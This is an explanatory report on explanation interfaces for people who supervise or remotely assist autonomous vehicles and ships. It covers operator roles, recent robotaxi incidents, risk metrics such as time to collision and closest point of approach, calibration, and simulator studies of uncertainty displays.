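# Explanation interfaces for operators of autonomous vehicles: showing risk, and measuring trust, interpretability and workload

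## Who the operators are and what they have to decide

An explanation interface is a display, sound or dialogue that informs the operator of an autonomous vehicle about what the vehicle has detected, how much risk its software assigns to the situation, what the vehicle will do next and why. The operator is the person responsible for the vehicle, such as a driver who supervises the automation from the driver's seat, a control-room employee who helps a driverless taxi past an obstacle, or someone ashore who oversees a ship with nobody on the bridge. A passenger without this responsibility is not an operator. Designers build these interfaces to help the operator make a decision, often within seconds, and human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, test whether the interfaces help.

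One such decision came up in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026, when a driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped for a school bus on the opposite side of an undivided road. Children were boarding, and the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, so Texas law required drivers to wait. The car's software sent a question to a remote operator in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The operator answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (National Transportation Safety Board, 2026) also reports that five other vehicles passed the bus and that there was no crash.

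The NTSB's preliminary findings do not include how long the operator took or what was on the operator's screen. Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that its cars receive an answer, on average, within "a matter of seconds". The senator's office published Waymo's letter in a set of seven company replies, which begins with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 for a software update, after earlier incidents with school buses. The problem continued after the recall. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the US road safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November.

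### The roles

Operators differ in what they decide and how long they have to decide. For cars, the standard SAE J3016 grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the system alerts them. At Level 4, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop without human help, though it drives only in certain areas or conditions.

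| Operator | Decision | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Driver who supervises (Level 2) | Whether to intervene, usually without any prompt | Often a second or two |
| Driver who takes over on request (Level 3) | How to resume control after a warning | Several seconds |
| Remote monitor | Whether anything on the screens needs attention | Long quiet stretches, then very little |
| Remote assistant | How to answer a vehicle's question, or whether to approve its plan | Seconds or longer, while the vehicle waits or drives on by itself |
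| Remote driver | How to steer, brake and accelerate | Fractions of a second, less the delay of the connection |
| Supervisor of an autonomous ship | Whether to let a planned course change stand | Usually minutes |

Supervisors of uncrewed aircraft face a choice much like the ship supervisor's, at higher speeds.

Companies and regulators use the names of the remote roles loosely. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) proposes distinguishing the roles by how the vehicle uses the human's input. Driving software senses the surroundings, plans a path and a speed, and then acts through steering, throttle and brakes. If the software uses the human's input while it senses or plans, the human is a remote assistant and the vehicle still does the driving. If the input goes directly to the controllers or actuators, the human is a remote driver.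 The operator's equipment doesn't determine the role. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a car mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, and an operator uses a steering wheel and pedals to "drive" over it. This is still remote assistance because the car treats the input only as information that the way is clear.

They do not treat remote monitoring as a separate form of operation, because people can monitor effectively only if they know what to look for. The term is still useful as the name of a job, since some companies have staff who do it and others don't. Zoox's letter to the senator describes staff who monitor the fleet and give guidance when a robotaxi requests it, whereas Waymo's agents watch no vehicle until a request arrives. Shi and colleagues require an assistant to monitor the car in one situation, when the assistant sends it somewhere its software would not have gone, for instance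 by declaring an area drivable where the car had detected an object. The car's own collision avoidance may then no longer be reliable.

### Advice at Waymo, control at Tesla

According to Waymo's letter, its agents give advice that the driving system can reject, and the system usually resolves the problem before an agent responds to its request for help. One tool goes further, letting a specially trained agent prompt a car stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo had never used this tool outside training. Whether it would count as remote driving under Shi and colleagues' test depends on where in the software the prompt goes, which is unclear from the letter.

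Tesla's letter of 26 March 2026 describes operators who can do much more. They may advise the car, change its path, or send it single commands, such as a short nudge forwards or backwards. If all of that fails, they may take direct control, but only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less (or, according to another passage of the letter, only when it is at a standstill). They may then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla's reason is that the operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it.

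Low speed has not prevented collisions. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, citing TechCrunch, describes two collisions in Austin that apparently happened while the cars were being driven remotely. Both cars had a safety monitor on board and no passengers. In July 2025, a remote operator took over at the monitor's request, sped up, and drove over the kerb into a metal fence. In January 2026, a remote operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph, within Tesla's speed cap. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports a further Tesla filing that formally classes a crash as a remote operator collision.

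Remote drivers depend on a live picture more than remote assistants do. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a delay limit for remote assistance. Companies reported average one-way delays ranging from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Tesla, the only one of the seven companies whose staff drive cars remotely, gave no figure. None of the seven disclosed how often its staff step in.

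Delay seems unlikely to have caused the Austin error, although the senator's report also raises it as a possibility. The stop arms were out before the car sent its question and still out when it drove past, so a picture half a second old would also have shown them out. The report's other criticism is stronger. Every company assured the senator that its software would disregard dangerous advice, but in Austin the software followed it. A car can check a suggested path against the objects its sensors detect, but it has much less to check a human's answer against when it has asked what a set of lights means. Although the Michigan operator was only an assistant by Shi and colleagues' test, the operator's one-word answer still determined what the car did.

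Assistants also do more than answer questions. After a Waymo car struck a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, California, the NTSB found that an agent in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The questions assistants receive also change as the software improves. Motional, another robotaxi developer, states in its letter that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. An interface designed for the typical requests of one year may therefore be poorly suited to those of the next.

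### What a good interface has to achieve

Researchers who ask whether a better screen would have changed the operator's answer use a small vocabulary, much of it older than driverless cars.

In 1995, the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley described three levels of *situation awareness*: perceiving what is there, understanding it, and projecting what comes next. In the case of the Austin bus, level 1 is seeing the flashing lights and extended arms, level 2 is understanding that they mean the car must wait, and level 3 is expecting that a child may step into the road. The "No" suggests a lapse at level 1 or 2, though the NTSB has not established which.

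*Transparency* is the extent to which an interface shows the system's inputs, reasoning, decisions and plans. Zoox says its staff can see what the driving system detects, including sounds, and what it plans to do, which makes their tool more transparent than a plain camera feed. *Interpretability* is how well the operator can work out from the interface what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. A screen showing every laser measurement and every path the software considered would be highly transparent but hard to interpret, because most people could not make sense of it in five seconds.

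John Lee and Katrina See defined *trust* in 2004 as an attitude, the belief that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Reliance* is the behaviour of accepting the system's action or advice instead of overriding it. A remote assistant with a queue of requests may rely on a car's plan without much trust in it, because checking would take too long. A driver who trusts the lane-keeping system completely may still steer by hand because she enjoys it.

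A sensible goal for designers is therefore *calibrated trust* rather than more trust. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how well the system performs in each situation. A driver with calibrated trust lets the car steer on a clear motorway and takes the wheel in roadworks where old and new lane markings overlap.

*Mental workload* is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task uses. An assistant who has to read three camera views while talking to an anxious passenger may have no capacity left to notice a stop arm. Reading each explanation on the screen uses the same capacity, so an interface can improve an operator's understanding and still slow the decision.

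### The automation conundrum

Endsley's "automation conundrum" is that the more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisor is to notice a rare failure and be able to take over. After long stretches without error, supervisors come to see checking as wasted effort and turn their attention elsewhere. They also understand the situation less well than they would if they were steering, and they get little practice at recovering from problems.

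A supervisor who relaxes as the system improves can cancel out the improvement. Suppose a system fails in 100 of every 10,000 situations and an alert supervisor catches 95% of the failures, so 5 get through. Engineers then cut the failures to 10 in 10,000. If the supervisor has relaxed and now catches only half, 5 still get through. The number of failures that get through is the number of situations times the failure rate times the share the supervisor misses, so a tenfold fall in the failure rate brings no gain if the share missed rises tenfold.

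Remote assistance avoids part of the problem because the vehicle requests help, so nobody has to watch an uneventful road. But the vehicle must be able to detect its own uncertainty, and if it misreads a scene with full confidence, it sends no request. Assistants can also become less attentive. Most requests at Waymo resolve themselves before an agent replies, so agents might naturally start treating them as routine, although neither Waymo nor the NTSB has published evidence that this happened in Austin.

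### What the rules ask for

Germany has gone furthest in defining the operator's role in law. Since 2021, its Road Traffic Act has provided for Level 4 vehicles in regular operation and for a "technical supervisor". A 2022 ordinance sets out the supervisor's duties in more detail. As Shi and colleagues summarise the rules, a vehicle that reaches its limits or cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule must inform the supervisor "clearly and perceptibly" and provide the necessary information. The supervisor then approves a manoeuvre the vehicle has offered or suggests another. The vehicle must still check the manoeuvre and refuse it if it would endanger someone. The supervisor does not have to watch continuously, but must investigate what triggered an emergency stop before the vehicle moves again. These duties make the technical supervisor a remote assistant. Remote driving became legal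 on German public roads only in December 2025, under a separate ordinance limited to five years.

BSI's *Human factors for remote operations of vehicles* (BSI Flex 1887, second version, January 2025) is a voluntary British guide for organisations whose remote operators can assist with the driving task or take it over. Its subjects include how to select and train operators, keep them competent and design their workstations. The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, according to Senator Markey's office. Companies there refer instead to a best practice that an industry consortium issued in 2023, and Waymo had an outside firm audit its programme against that best practice in 2025.

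The German duty to provide "the necessary information" is the closest of these to a requirement for an explanation interface, but it leaves the hard choices to the designer. The designer must first choose a risk quantity, a computed value that represents danger. The most familiar one, time to collision, is the gap to another road user divided by the closing speed. It would have been no use in Austin, where the car and the bus were both standing still. The designer must then display the chosen quantity so that an operator can read it at a glance, and decide which reasons to show with it. The operator then waits, approves or overrides. Testing whether the interface improved that decision means measuring the operator's trust, reliance, understanding of the vehicle and mental effort.

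## Choose the risk quantity and compute it

Engineers have many formulas for measuring how dangerous a traffic situation is. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) reviews a large set of them and lists their uses, such as choosing test cases and monitoring a vehicle while it drives, but the list does not include informing a human operator. A designer who uses one of these formulas in a display therefore has to work out which of the operator's decisions it can help with and when it will mislead the operator.

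### Time to collision, headway and required braking

*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces time to collision (TTC) to Hayward in 1972 and calls it the most used of these quantities. Two others can be computed from the same measurements. Time headway is the time a car would take to reach the spot where the car in front is now. Required braking is the constant deceleration that would bring the closing speed to zero just before the cars touch.

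- TTC = gap ÷ closing speed
- Time headway = gap ÷ own speed
- Required braking = closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap)

Suppose an automated car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) comes up behind another car. The table compares a slow car farther ahead with a faster one close ahead.

| | Distant car: 12 m/s, 40 m ahead | Close car: 18 m/s, 10 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Closing speed | 8 m/s | 2 m/s |
| TTC | 5 s | 5 s |
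| Time headway | 2 s | 0.5 s |
| Required braking | 0.8 m/s² | 0.2 m/s² |

TTC is the same for the distant car and the close car, though few drivers would call the situations alike. The automation has to slow down soon behind the distant car but can do it gently. It hardly needs to brake behind the close car as long as that car keeps its speed.

In these simple forms, TTC and required braking both assume that the car in front will keep its speed. If it instead makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s², and the automated car brakes equally hard one second later, the automated car stops 4 m short of the distant car but hits the close car after 1.4 seconds, still closing at 10 m/s. A version of TTC that includes the front car's deceleration would drop sharply, but only once the braking had begun, whereas headway to the close car is short from the start.

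Traffic data show the same pattern. Mamdoohi, Zavareh and colleagues compared several indicators and found that headway was also below its critical threshold in almost all the conflicts TTC identified, but many events with a dangerously short headway had a safe TTC.

The three quantities suit different moments. Headway helps a driver decide whether the automation is following too closely before anything has gone wrong, and regulators in several countries use it for recommendations and fines. Required braking helps the driver judge whether the automation's ordinary braking will be enough. The most direct quantity for the decision to intervene is the time left before braking can no longer prevent a collision, which *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* lists as "time to brake". With full braking of 8 m/s², it is 4.5 seconds for the distant car and 4.9 for the close one, and the driver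 has to react within that time.

TTC is least reliable at junctions, where cars turn and slow down. It is infinite whenever the cars are predicted to miss each other, however narrowly. If one car will clear the crossing point half a second before another arrives, TTC gives no sign of danger. The review's alternative is the predictive encroachment time, the difference between the two cars' arrival times at the crossing point, which is half a second in this example.

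### Closest point of approach

Ships cross each other's paths at all angles, so their navigators use the closest point of approach (CPA) and the time to it (TCPA). The calculation uses the target's position relative to one's own ship, x miles east and y miles north, and its relative velocity, u knots east and w knots north. The relative velocity is the target's velocity minus one's own.

- TCPA = −(x·u + y·w) ÷ (u² + w²)
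- CPA = √[(x + u·TCPA)² + (y + w·TCPA)²]

If a target is 3 nautical miles east and 4 north, with a relative velocity of 6 knots west and 12 south, then u is −6 and w is −12. TCPA is (18 + 48) ÷ (36 + 144) = 0.367 hours, or 22 minutes. By then the target will be 0.8 nautical miles east and 0.4 south, so the CPA is about 0.9 nautical miles. A negative TCPA would mean the ships had already passed their closest point.

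The result is sensitive to small errors in the measured velocity. If the westward component is really 7 knots instead of 6, the CPA falls to 0.6 miles, and at 9 knots the ships collide. A supervisor who sees "0.9" with no margin of error could easily take it for a safe distance.

The formulas also assume that both ships hold their course and speed, but the supervisor usually has to decide whether to allow a planned course change. Suppose one's own ship is heading north at 12 knots and the target is heading west at 6. On the present courses, one's own ship passes ahead of the target. An immediate turn of 15 degrees to starboard would cut the CPA to about 0.1 miles, while a turn of 30 degrees would take the ship behind the target with a CPA of about 1.1 miles. The software therefore has to compute the CPA for the planned course as well as the present one. *Operationalising Automation Transparency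 for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues) marks a target as the highest risk when its predicted CPA falls below a set minimum, but that warning can be wrong if the ship doesn't follow the course used in the prediction.

CPA has a counterpart on the road, the distance of closest encounter. When that distance is zero, the time to the closest encounter is the TTC.

### Collision probability

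All of these formulas predict a single future, but a simulation can allow for several. The software picks a plausible behaviour for each nearby road user, such as braking, turning or carrying on, simulates the next few seconds and records whether the vehicle hits anything. It repeats this with new behaviours, and the collision probability is the share of simulated futures that end in a collision.

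If 30 of 1,000 futures do, the estimate is 3%. Another 1,000 futures would give a slightly different count. The typical sampling error is √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the estimated probability and n is the number of futures. Here it is √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0054, or about half a percentage point. About 95% of such estimates fall within twice that distance of the simulation's true value. An operator comparing plans rated at 3.0% and 3.5% on this basis has no good reason to prefer either.

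A probability of 3% would also be very high for ordinary driving. A car that faced it every five seconds would crash about once every three minutes. More realistic probabilities are much harder to estimate by sampling. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, then nine times out of ten a run of 1,000 futures contains no collision, and the display would read 0%. Estimating the probability to within a tenth of its value takes about a million futures.

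Simulating more futures does not correct errors in the model, and the half-point margin does not include them. Suppose all 30 collisions happened in futures where the car in front braked hard, and real drivers brake hard twice as often as simulated ones. The true probability would then be nearer 6%, but simulating a million futures would only narrow the margin around 3%.

Sometimes a formula can replace the simulation. *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (He, Happee and Wang, 2023) describes a model that calculates how hard a neighbouring vehicle would have to accelerate or brake to cause a collision after a given time, then uses a bell-shaped distribution to estimate how likely that is. The model checks times of up to three seconds and keeps the highest probability. For contact within three seconds, the close car in the earlier example would have to brake at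 0.9 m/s², and the distant car at 3.6 m/s². The close car therefore gets the higher probability, although both have the same TTC.

A collision probability is most useful to an operator who has time to compare plans, such as a remote assistant deciding whether a car should wait or go. It means little unless the operator also knows the time span it covers ("in the next five seconds") and whether the simulated vehicle tries to avoid the crash. If the vehicle does, a low probability may only mean that it is expected to brake very hard.

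### Expected harm

A 3% chance of scraping a kerb matters less than a 3% chance of hitting a lorry. To include the difference, engineers multiply the probability of each outcome by its severity and add up the results:

Expected harm = sum of (probability × severity)

The difficulty is choosing a unit for severity. The model that He and colleagues describe uses crash energy. For moving vehicles, its risk is

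probability × ½ × M × β² × (closing speed)²

where M is the mass of one's own vehicle and β is the other vehicle's share of the combined mass. With a 3% probability and a closing speed of 10 m/s, a 1.5-tonne car that may hit an identical car has an expected harm of about 560 joules. If the other vehicle is a 30-tonne lorry, it is about 2,000 joules.

This is reasonable for the people inside the car, because hitting something heavier changes their speed more. But it badly underestimates the harm to a pedestrian. A 75 kg person barely slows a car, so the same formula gives about 5 joules, less than a hundredth of the figure for the other car. A designer who used it for city streets would rank the collision most likely to kill someone as the least serious. A severity measure for city streets has to include harm to people outside the vehicle.

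Expected harm can help a remote assistant choose between plans that endanger different people. But it is the same for a 10% chance of minor damage and a 0.1% chance of harm a hundred times worse, and operators may want to handle those differently. Showing probability and severity separately lets them make that distinction.

### Confidence and the need for help

These calculations depend on the vehicle having identified the objects around it correctly. Its confidence in its own perception is a separate quantity. A neural network that sorts objects into classes typically produces a raw score for each class, and a standard formula turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

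Confidence in a class = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes

With a score of 3 for "stop arm extended" and 1 for "stop arm folded", the network's confidence in "extended" is 88%.

The formula assumes that the right answer is one of the listed classes. If a network processes a kind of object that was not in its training data, it must still divide 100% of the probability among those classes, and it may assign most of it to a wrong one. Engineers can catch some of these errors by training several networks separately and checking whether they agree, though networks trained on the same examples may make the same mistake.

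Low confidence and high danger are different things. A car may assign a 99% probability to a stationary lorry blocking its lane, which is dangerous, and only 50% to a distant vehicle being a van rather than a minibus, which hardly matters. Confidence is most useful to a remote assistant answering a question about the scene, because it can direct attention to the doubtful detail. For example, an assistant looking at a school bus needs to know when the car has identified the bus but has low confidence about its stop arms.

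A remote monitor has a different problem, which is choosing the vehicle to look at. For this, engineers can estimate the probability that each vehicle will need help within, say, ten minutes. They take past records of the fleet and fit a formula such as

Probability of needing help = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

where s is a score that rises with each source of difficulty. If s starts at −4, and roadworks add 2 and heavy rain adds 1, a car on a clear, dry road has a probability of 1.8%, while one approaching roadworks in heavy rain has a probability of 27%.

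The main weakness of this method is its records. If they include only the vehicles that asked for help, a car that misreads a scene and drives on without asking counts as a success. The records also go out of date. If the typical requests change, as they did at Motional, a formula fitted to the old records would direct monitors to the wrong cars. The probability at which the software should alert the monitor depends on how many vehicles one person watches.

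### Check that the probabilities are calibrated

A stated probability is calibrated if it matches how often the event happens, so events given a 10% probability should occur about one time in ten. Engineers check this by recording each forecast and its outcome, grouping the forecasts by stated probability and counting how often the event followed in each group. The invented figures below are for a system that forecasts whether a vehicle will need help within ten minutes.

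| Stated probability | Forecasts | Vehicles that needed help | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,000 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 104 | 10.4% |
| 30% | 400 | 168 | 42% |
| 60% | 100 | 81 | 81% |

The same formula for sampling error shows which differences matter. For the 1,000 forecasts of 10%, the standard error is about one percentage point, so an observed frequency of 10.4% is consistent with the forecast. For the 400 forecasts of 30%, the standard error is 2.3 points, but the observed frequency is 42%, which is 12 points above the forecast. The system works well for quiet vehicles but understates the need for help when that need is greatest, which is when a monitor relies on the system most. Engineers can correct this by displaying 42% whenever the system computes 30%, and then checking the correction on new data.

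The forecasts have to be reasonably independent. A system that makes a forecast every second produces 600 in ten minutes, nearly all about the same event, and counting them separately makes the evidence look far stronger than it is.

Collision probabilities are much harder to check because collisions are rare. If each forecast is 1 in 10,000, engineers would need a million forecasts to expect 100 collisions. They can check forecasts of near misses instead, but a model that is right about near misses may still be wrong about how many of them become crashes. Operators can also make accurate forecasts look exaggerated, because a driver who brakes every time the display shows a high risk prevents most of the predicted collisions. Testing the forecasts in simulation, without an operator who can react to them, avoids this problem.

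Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If 2% of vehicles need help in any ten minutes, a system that forecasts 2% for every vehicle is perfectly calibrated but does not help an operator choose between them. Engineers therefore also check how well a warning threshold separates critical situations from harmless ones. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* measures this with sensitivity, the share of critical situations that trigger a warning, and specificity, the share of harmless situations that do not.

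### The risk people feel

Drivers intervene because a situation feels dangerous, not because of a computed probability. He et al. point out that a driver who misjudges the risk may take over needlessly or fail to recognise a danger that requires it. Researchers have therefore built models that predict perceived risk, which need to be treated separately from the formulas for actual danger.

One of these models is the driver's risk field, which Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, introduced. They treat perceived risk as the driver's belief about how likely an event is, multiplied by its consequence. The belief takes the form of a field spread over the road ahead, highest near the car and wider but lower further away. At a distance x ahead and y to the side, the field is

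s × (x − speed × preview time)² × e^(−y² ÷ 2σ²)

where the width σ grows with x, the preview time is how far ahead in time the driver looks, and s sets how steeply the field falls off. When they combined the field with a controller that kept the risk below a threshold, the simulated driving agreed with published findings on human drivers in seven kinds of situation, including bends, overtaking and oncoming traffic. The data behind the field came from few people. According to *Quantifying the Individual Differences of Driver' Risk Perception* (2022), eight participants each completed 308 trials in a simulator, in which they steered around an obstacle and gave a number for the steering it needed.

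This form of the field uses the distance to the car in front but not that car's speed. With a preview time of three seconds, the field's value is about six times as high at the close car as at the distant one in the earlier example.

He and colleagues proposed a different model in 2023, potential collision avoidance difficulty (PCAD). Its central idea is that a situation feels risky when a collision would be hard to avoid:

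Perceived risk = smallest change of velocity that avoids a collision × (own speed ÷ reference speed)^α

The change of velocity can come from braking, steering or both, and the exponent α sets how much speed adds to the feeling of risk. In the car example, if the cars are 2 m wide, moving sideways at 0.4 m/s would clear either one within its TTC of five seconds, so the basic calculation again does not distinguish them. PCAD also allows for uncertainty in both vehicles' movements. To simplify, suppose that either car in front might suddenly slow by 2 m/s. The necessary sideways speed rises to 0.5 m/s for the distant car and 0.8 m/s for the close one, so the close car now feels riskier.

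On two datasets, PCAD generally predicted people's ratings better than three other models, including the risk field, though it took longer to compute. It then did less well in a much larger test.

### The large rating study

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, showed simulated motorway videos to licensed drivers online between July and September 2023. They scripted 105 events of four types: a car ahead braked hard, a car merged in front and then braked, a car changed lanes towards the automated vehicle, or the automated vehicle merged into traffic. Each participant watched 16 events in six-second clips and rated the most dangerous moment of each clip from 0 to 10. The final dataset has 141,628 ratings from 2,164 people.

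Following distance affected the ratings far more than any other condition the researchers varied. In the hard-braking events, the effect size (eta squared, on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.321 for following distance and 0.006 for how hard the car in front braked. Part of this gap may come from the design, since the braking affects only some of an event's clips, while a short following distance is visible from the beginning. The cars also started only 5, 15 or 25 m apart at 80 to 120 km/h, so the longest headway was about 1.1 seconds. The ratings therefore give little information about how risky normal following distances feel.

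The participants probably also disagreed more than the final dataset suggests. To exclude people who weren't paying attention, the researchers removed a person's ratings for an event if they did not rise and fall roughly as the group's average did. 2,164 people rating 84 clips each would have produced about 182,000 ratings, so the screening removed more than a fifth, some of which may have been honest disagreement.

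One rating per clip doesn't show how perceived risk changed during the clip, so the researchers estimated this from the ratings, the scripted times of each manoeuvre and the typical rise and fall of perceived risk in a separate simulator study, where 25 people squeezed a pressure sensor as they felt more at risk. In a test on nine of the simulator events, the estimated curves differed from the recorded ones by 0.29 points on average. The curves can distinguish clips with similar peaks. Two clips had peaks of 5.4 and 5.1, but the average risk was 5.4 in the clip of close following and only 2.8 in the clip where the car ahead braked briefly.

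The researchers then tested whether three models could predict these curves from the vehicles' movements in events that the models had not been fitted to.

| Model | Average error on the 0–10 scale |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.51 |
| PCAD | 1.62 |
| Driver's risk field | 2.12 |

The network had the advantage of using 36 inputs, including averages over the preceding seconds, and of training on events of the same four types as the test events. When the researchers left one type out of training, the network's predictions for that type could be clearly off. For cars that merged and then braked, the average deviation across risk levels was 0.97 points, which fell to 0.09 after the network trained on ten examples. All three models predicted estimated curves rather than directly recorded feelings.

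The network gave more weight to different information at different times. While perceived risk was rising, it relied more on closing speed, acceleration and required braking, and while risk was falling, more on distance and speed. (The study's formula for required braking leaves out the 2, which would double the figures in the car example to 1.6 and 0.4 m/s². A designer who copies a threshold from one source has to check which formula it belongs to.)

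The study by He and colleagues did not compare the ratings with actual risk, so it is unclear from the results whether people worry too much or too little. Its participants also watched a screen and could not brake. In an explanation interface, it is safer to use such a model to predict where the driver's feeling and the computed danger are likely to differ. A driver 10 m behind a slightly slower car may feel alarmed while TTC is still 5 seconds, and headway would explain the alarm better. If the display presented predicted feelings as danger, it would repeat the driver's own misjudgement as a number.

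## Put the risk on the display

The designer has to choose how the operator will see or hear the risk that the software computes. Every form leaves out some of the information. The table compares eight forms for a vehicle whose software estimates a 3% probability of a collision within five seconds, plus or minus about one percentage point.

| Form | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Number ("3%") | The value | The margin of error and the time span, unless the display adds them |
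| Colour band (amber) | The range the value falls in | All differences within the range |
| Bar | The rough size, and whether it is growing | Small values, on an ordinary scale |
| Pulsing symbol | Whether the risk is high or low | The value itself |
| Shaded region of possible paths | Where the danger lies | The total probability |
| Head-up overlay on the windscreen | Which object the risk belongs to | Anything outside the driver's view |
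| Words ("cyclist may turn left") | The kind of danger | Its size |
| Sound | The moment the risk crosses a limit | Everything between one sound and the next |

A number preserves the most information about the risk, but people may not be able to use it. *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier argument that people in cars easily misread percentages or do not understand them at all. A driver may well think a 3% risk is small, although it is very high for ordinary driving. Conversely, "300 times the usual risk" could sound alarming even when the risk is still negligible.

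A designer who shows risk as a bar has to choose its scale. On a 10 cm bar that runs from 0 to 100%, a 3% risk takes up 3 mm and a risk of 1 in 10,000 is invisible. The designer could instead start the bar at 1 in 100,000 and let every 2 cm stand for a tenfold increase. The 3% risk then fills 7 cm and the 1 in 10,000 risk fills 2 cm. But an operator who reads this as an ordinary scale will think the 3% risk is three and a half times as high as the other, when it is 300 times as high.

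At 50 beats per minute, the beats of a pulse are 1.2 seconds apart, so a driver has to look for more than a second to judge the rate.

The designer of a shaded region has to decide how many of the possible paths to include. A region drawn around the likeliest 90% of simulated futures could leave out all of the 3% that end in a collision.

With an overlay, the driver doesn't have to look down and match a symbol to the scene, but the overlay covers part of the scene. Words can name a danger, which a colour cannot, but one operator may take "possible collision" to mean a 3% chance and another a 30% chance.

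Sound reaches an operator who is looking elsewhere, so it suits moments that need an immediate response. But it can quickly lose its effect. If a chime sounds whenever the collision probability reaches 3%, no collision will follow about 97 of every 100 chimes at that level, even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. An operator who judges the chime by what follows will learn to ignore it.

### Where to cut between green, amber and red

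Suppose a display shows green for risks below 1%, amber from 1% to 5% and red above 5%. A rise from 0.9% to 1.1% changes the colour, but a rise from 1.1% to 4.9% does not, so an operator looking at a steady amber light cannot see that the risk has more than quadrupled.

The colour may also flicker. If the true probability is 1% and the software simulates 1,000 futures at each update, the sampling error is about 0.3 percentage points. Estimates will fall on both sides of the limit, so the light could change at about every second update while nothing changes on the road. The designer can reduce the flicker by switching to amber at 1.5% and back to green only at 0.5%, but the warning will sometimes come later.

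Cutting the scale does little harm if the cut matches a decision. Suppose that stopping would prevent the collision. Stopping is then worthwhile when

probability × harm of the collision > cost of stopping

If the collision would be 50 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the operator should stop whenever its probability exceeds 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. A display that changes colour at 2% gives the operator enough information for this decision. With limits at 1% and 5% instead, amber covers both cases where the operator should stop and cases where the operator should carry on. If a lorry is following closely and stopping becomes twice as bad, the right limit rises to 4%.

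In *iRisk*, Mbelekani and Bengler (2025) propose a three-colour display of crash risk that would combine data about the driver's state, such as drowsiness, with data about the vehicle and the road. Green means that the risk is manageable, amber that the driver should be careful, and red that the risk of a collision is high and the driver should stop any risky behaviour. Tying each colour to advice is sensible, but the definitions don't give the probability at which one colour changes to the next. One colour would also cover problems that need different advice. Amber, for example, could mean a sleepy driver on an empty road or an alert driver in heavy traffic. iRisk was only a concept when they published it, and they had not yet tested it in an experiment or simulation.

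### Danger and confidence

A confidence display shows how sure the system is of its perception, prediction or advice. It can look just like a display of danger, but the driver should respond to it differently. A supervising driver should brake or steer when the danger is high, or make sure the car is doing so, but should look at the road and judge the situation independently when the system's confidence is low. If one amber light stands for both, the driver has to work out which one it means, possibly with only a second or two to act.

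Designers sometimes fade an object to show that the system is unsure about it. If the car is only 40% sure that a shape at the kerb is a child, a faded outline makes the shape harder to notice when the driver should check it. A dashed outline in a strong colour would show the same doubt and still attract attention.

Another technique, which Colley and colleagues (2023) cite from earlier work, is to show fewer levels of a value when it is less certain. A display might use five shades of risk for a clearly detected lorry but only "low" and "high" for a shape in fog. This keeps the operator from assuming the estimate is more precise than the data support.

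The driving experiments have mostly tested confidence displays, usually described as communicating "uncertainty". They therefore provide more evidence about showing a system's confidence than about showing the probability of a collision.

### A face, seven bars and a heartbeat

In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) wanted to correct the false belief that automation cannot fail. In a driving simulator, they displayed a stylised face with an uncertain expression among the car's instruments when the situation was unclear. The symbol was either shown or not. According to Colley and colleagues' (2023) summary, drivers who had the symbol took over with a longer time to collision and had higher trust and situation awareness.

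In the same year, Helldin and colleagues also used a simulator to test a row of seven bars, each standing for one level of uncertainty. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, report that drivers with the bars took over faster than those without, even though they spent longer looking away from the road and doing other tasks. They also trusted the automation less.

Kunze and colleagues wanted to show several levels of uncertainty with a human-like symbol. They chose an animated heartbeat, with the heart rate beside it as a number, over a face because people find it hard to identify slight differences between expressions. They tested it in a simulator with 34 participants in two groups, one with the heartbeat and one without. The car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes while the participants searched for targets on a tablet. As fog cut visibility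 in steps from about 1,000 m to 90 m, the displayed heart rate rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute. The screen flashed red for half a second at each increase.

The car failed only once. In the thickest fog, it requested a takeover seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle, while another vehicle was passing on the right.

| Average during the takeover | With heartbeat | Without |
|---|---|---|
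| Shortest time to collision | 2.8 s | 1.6 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.1 s | 2.4 s |

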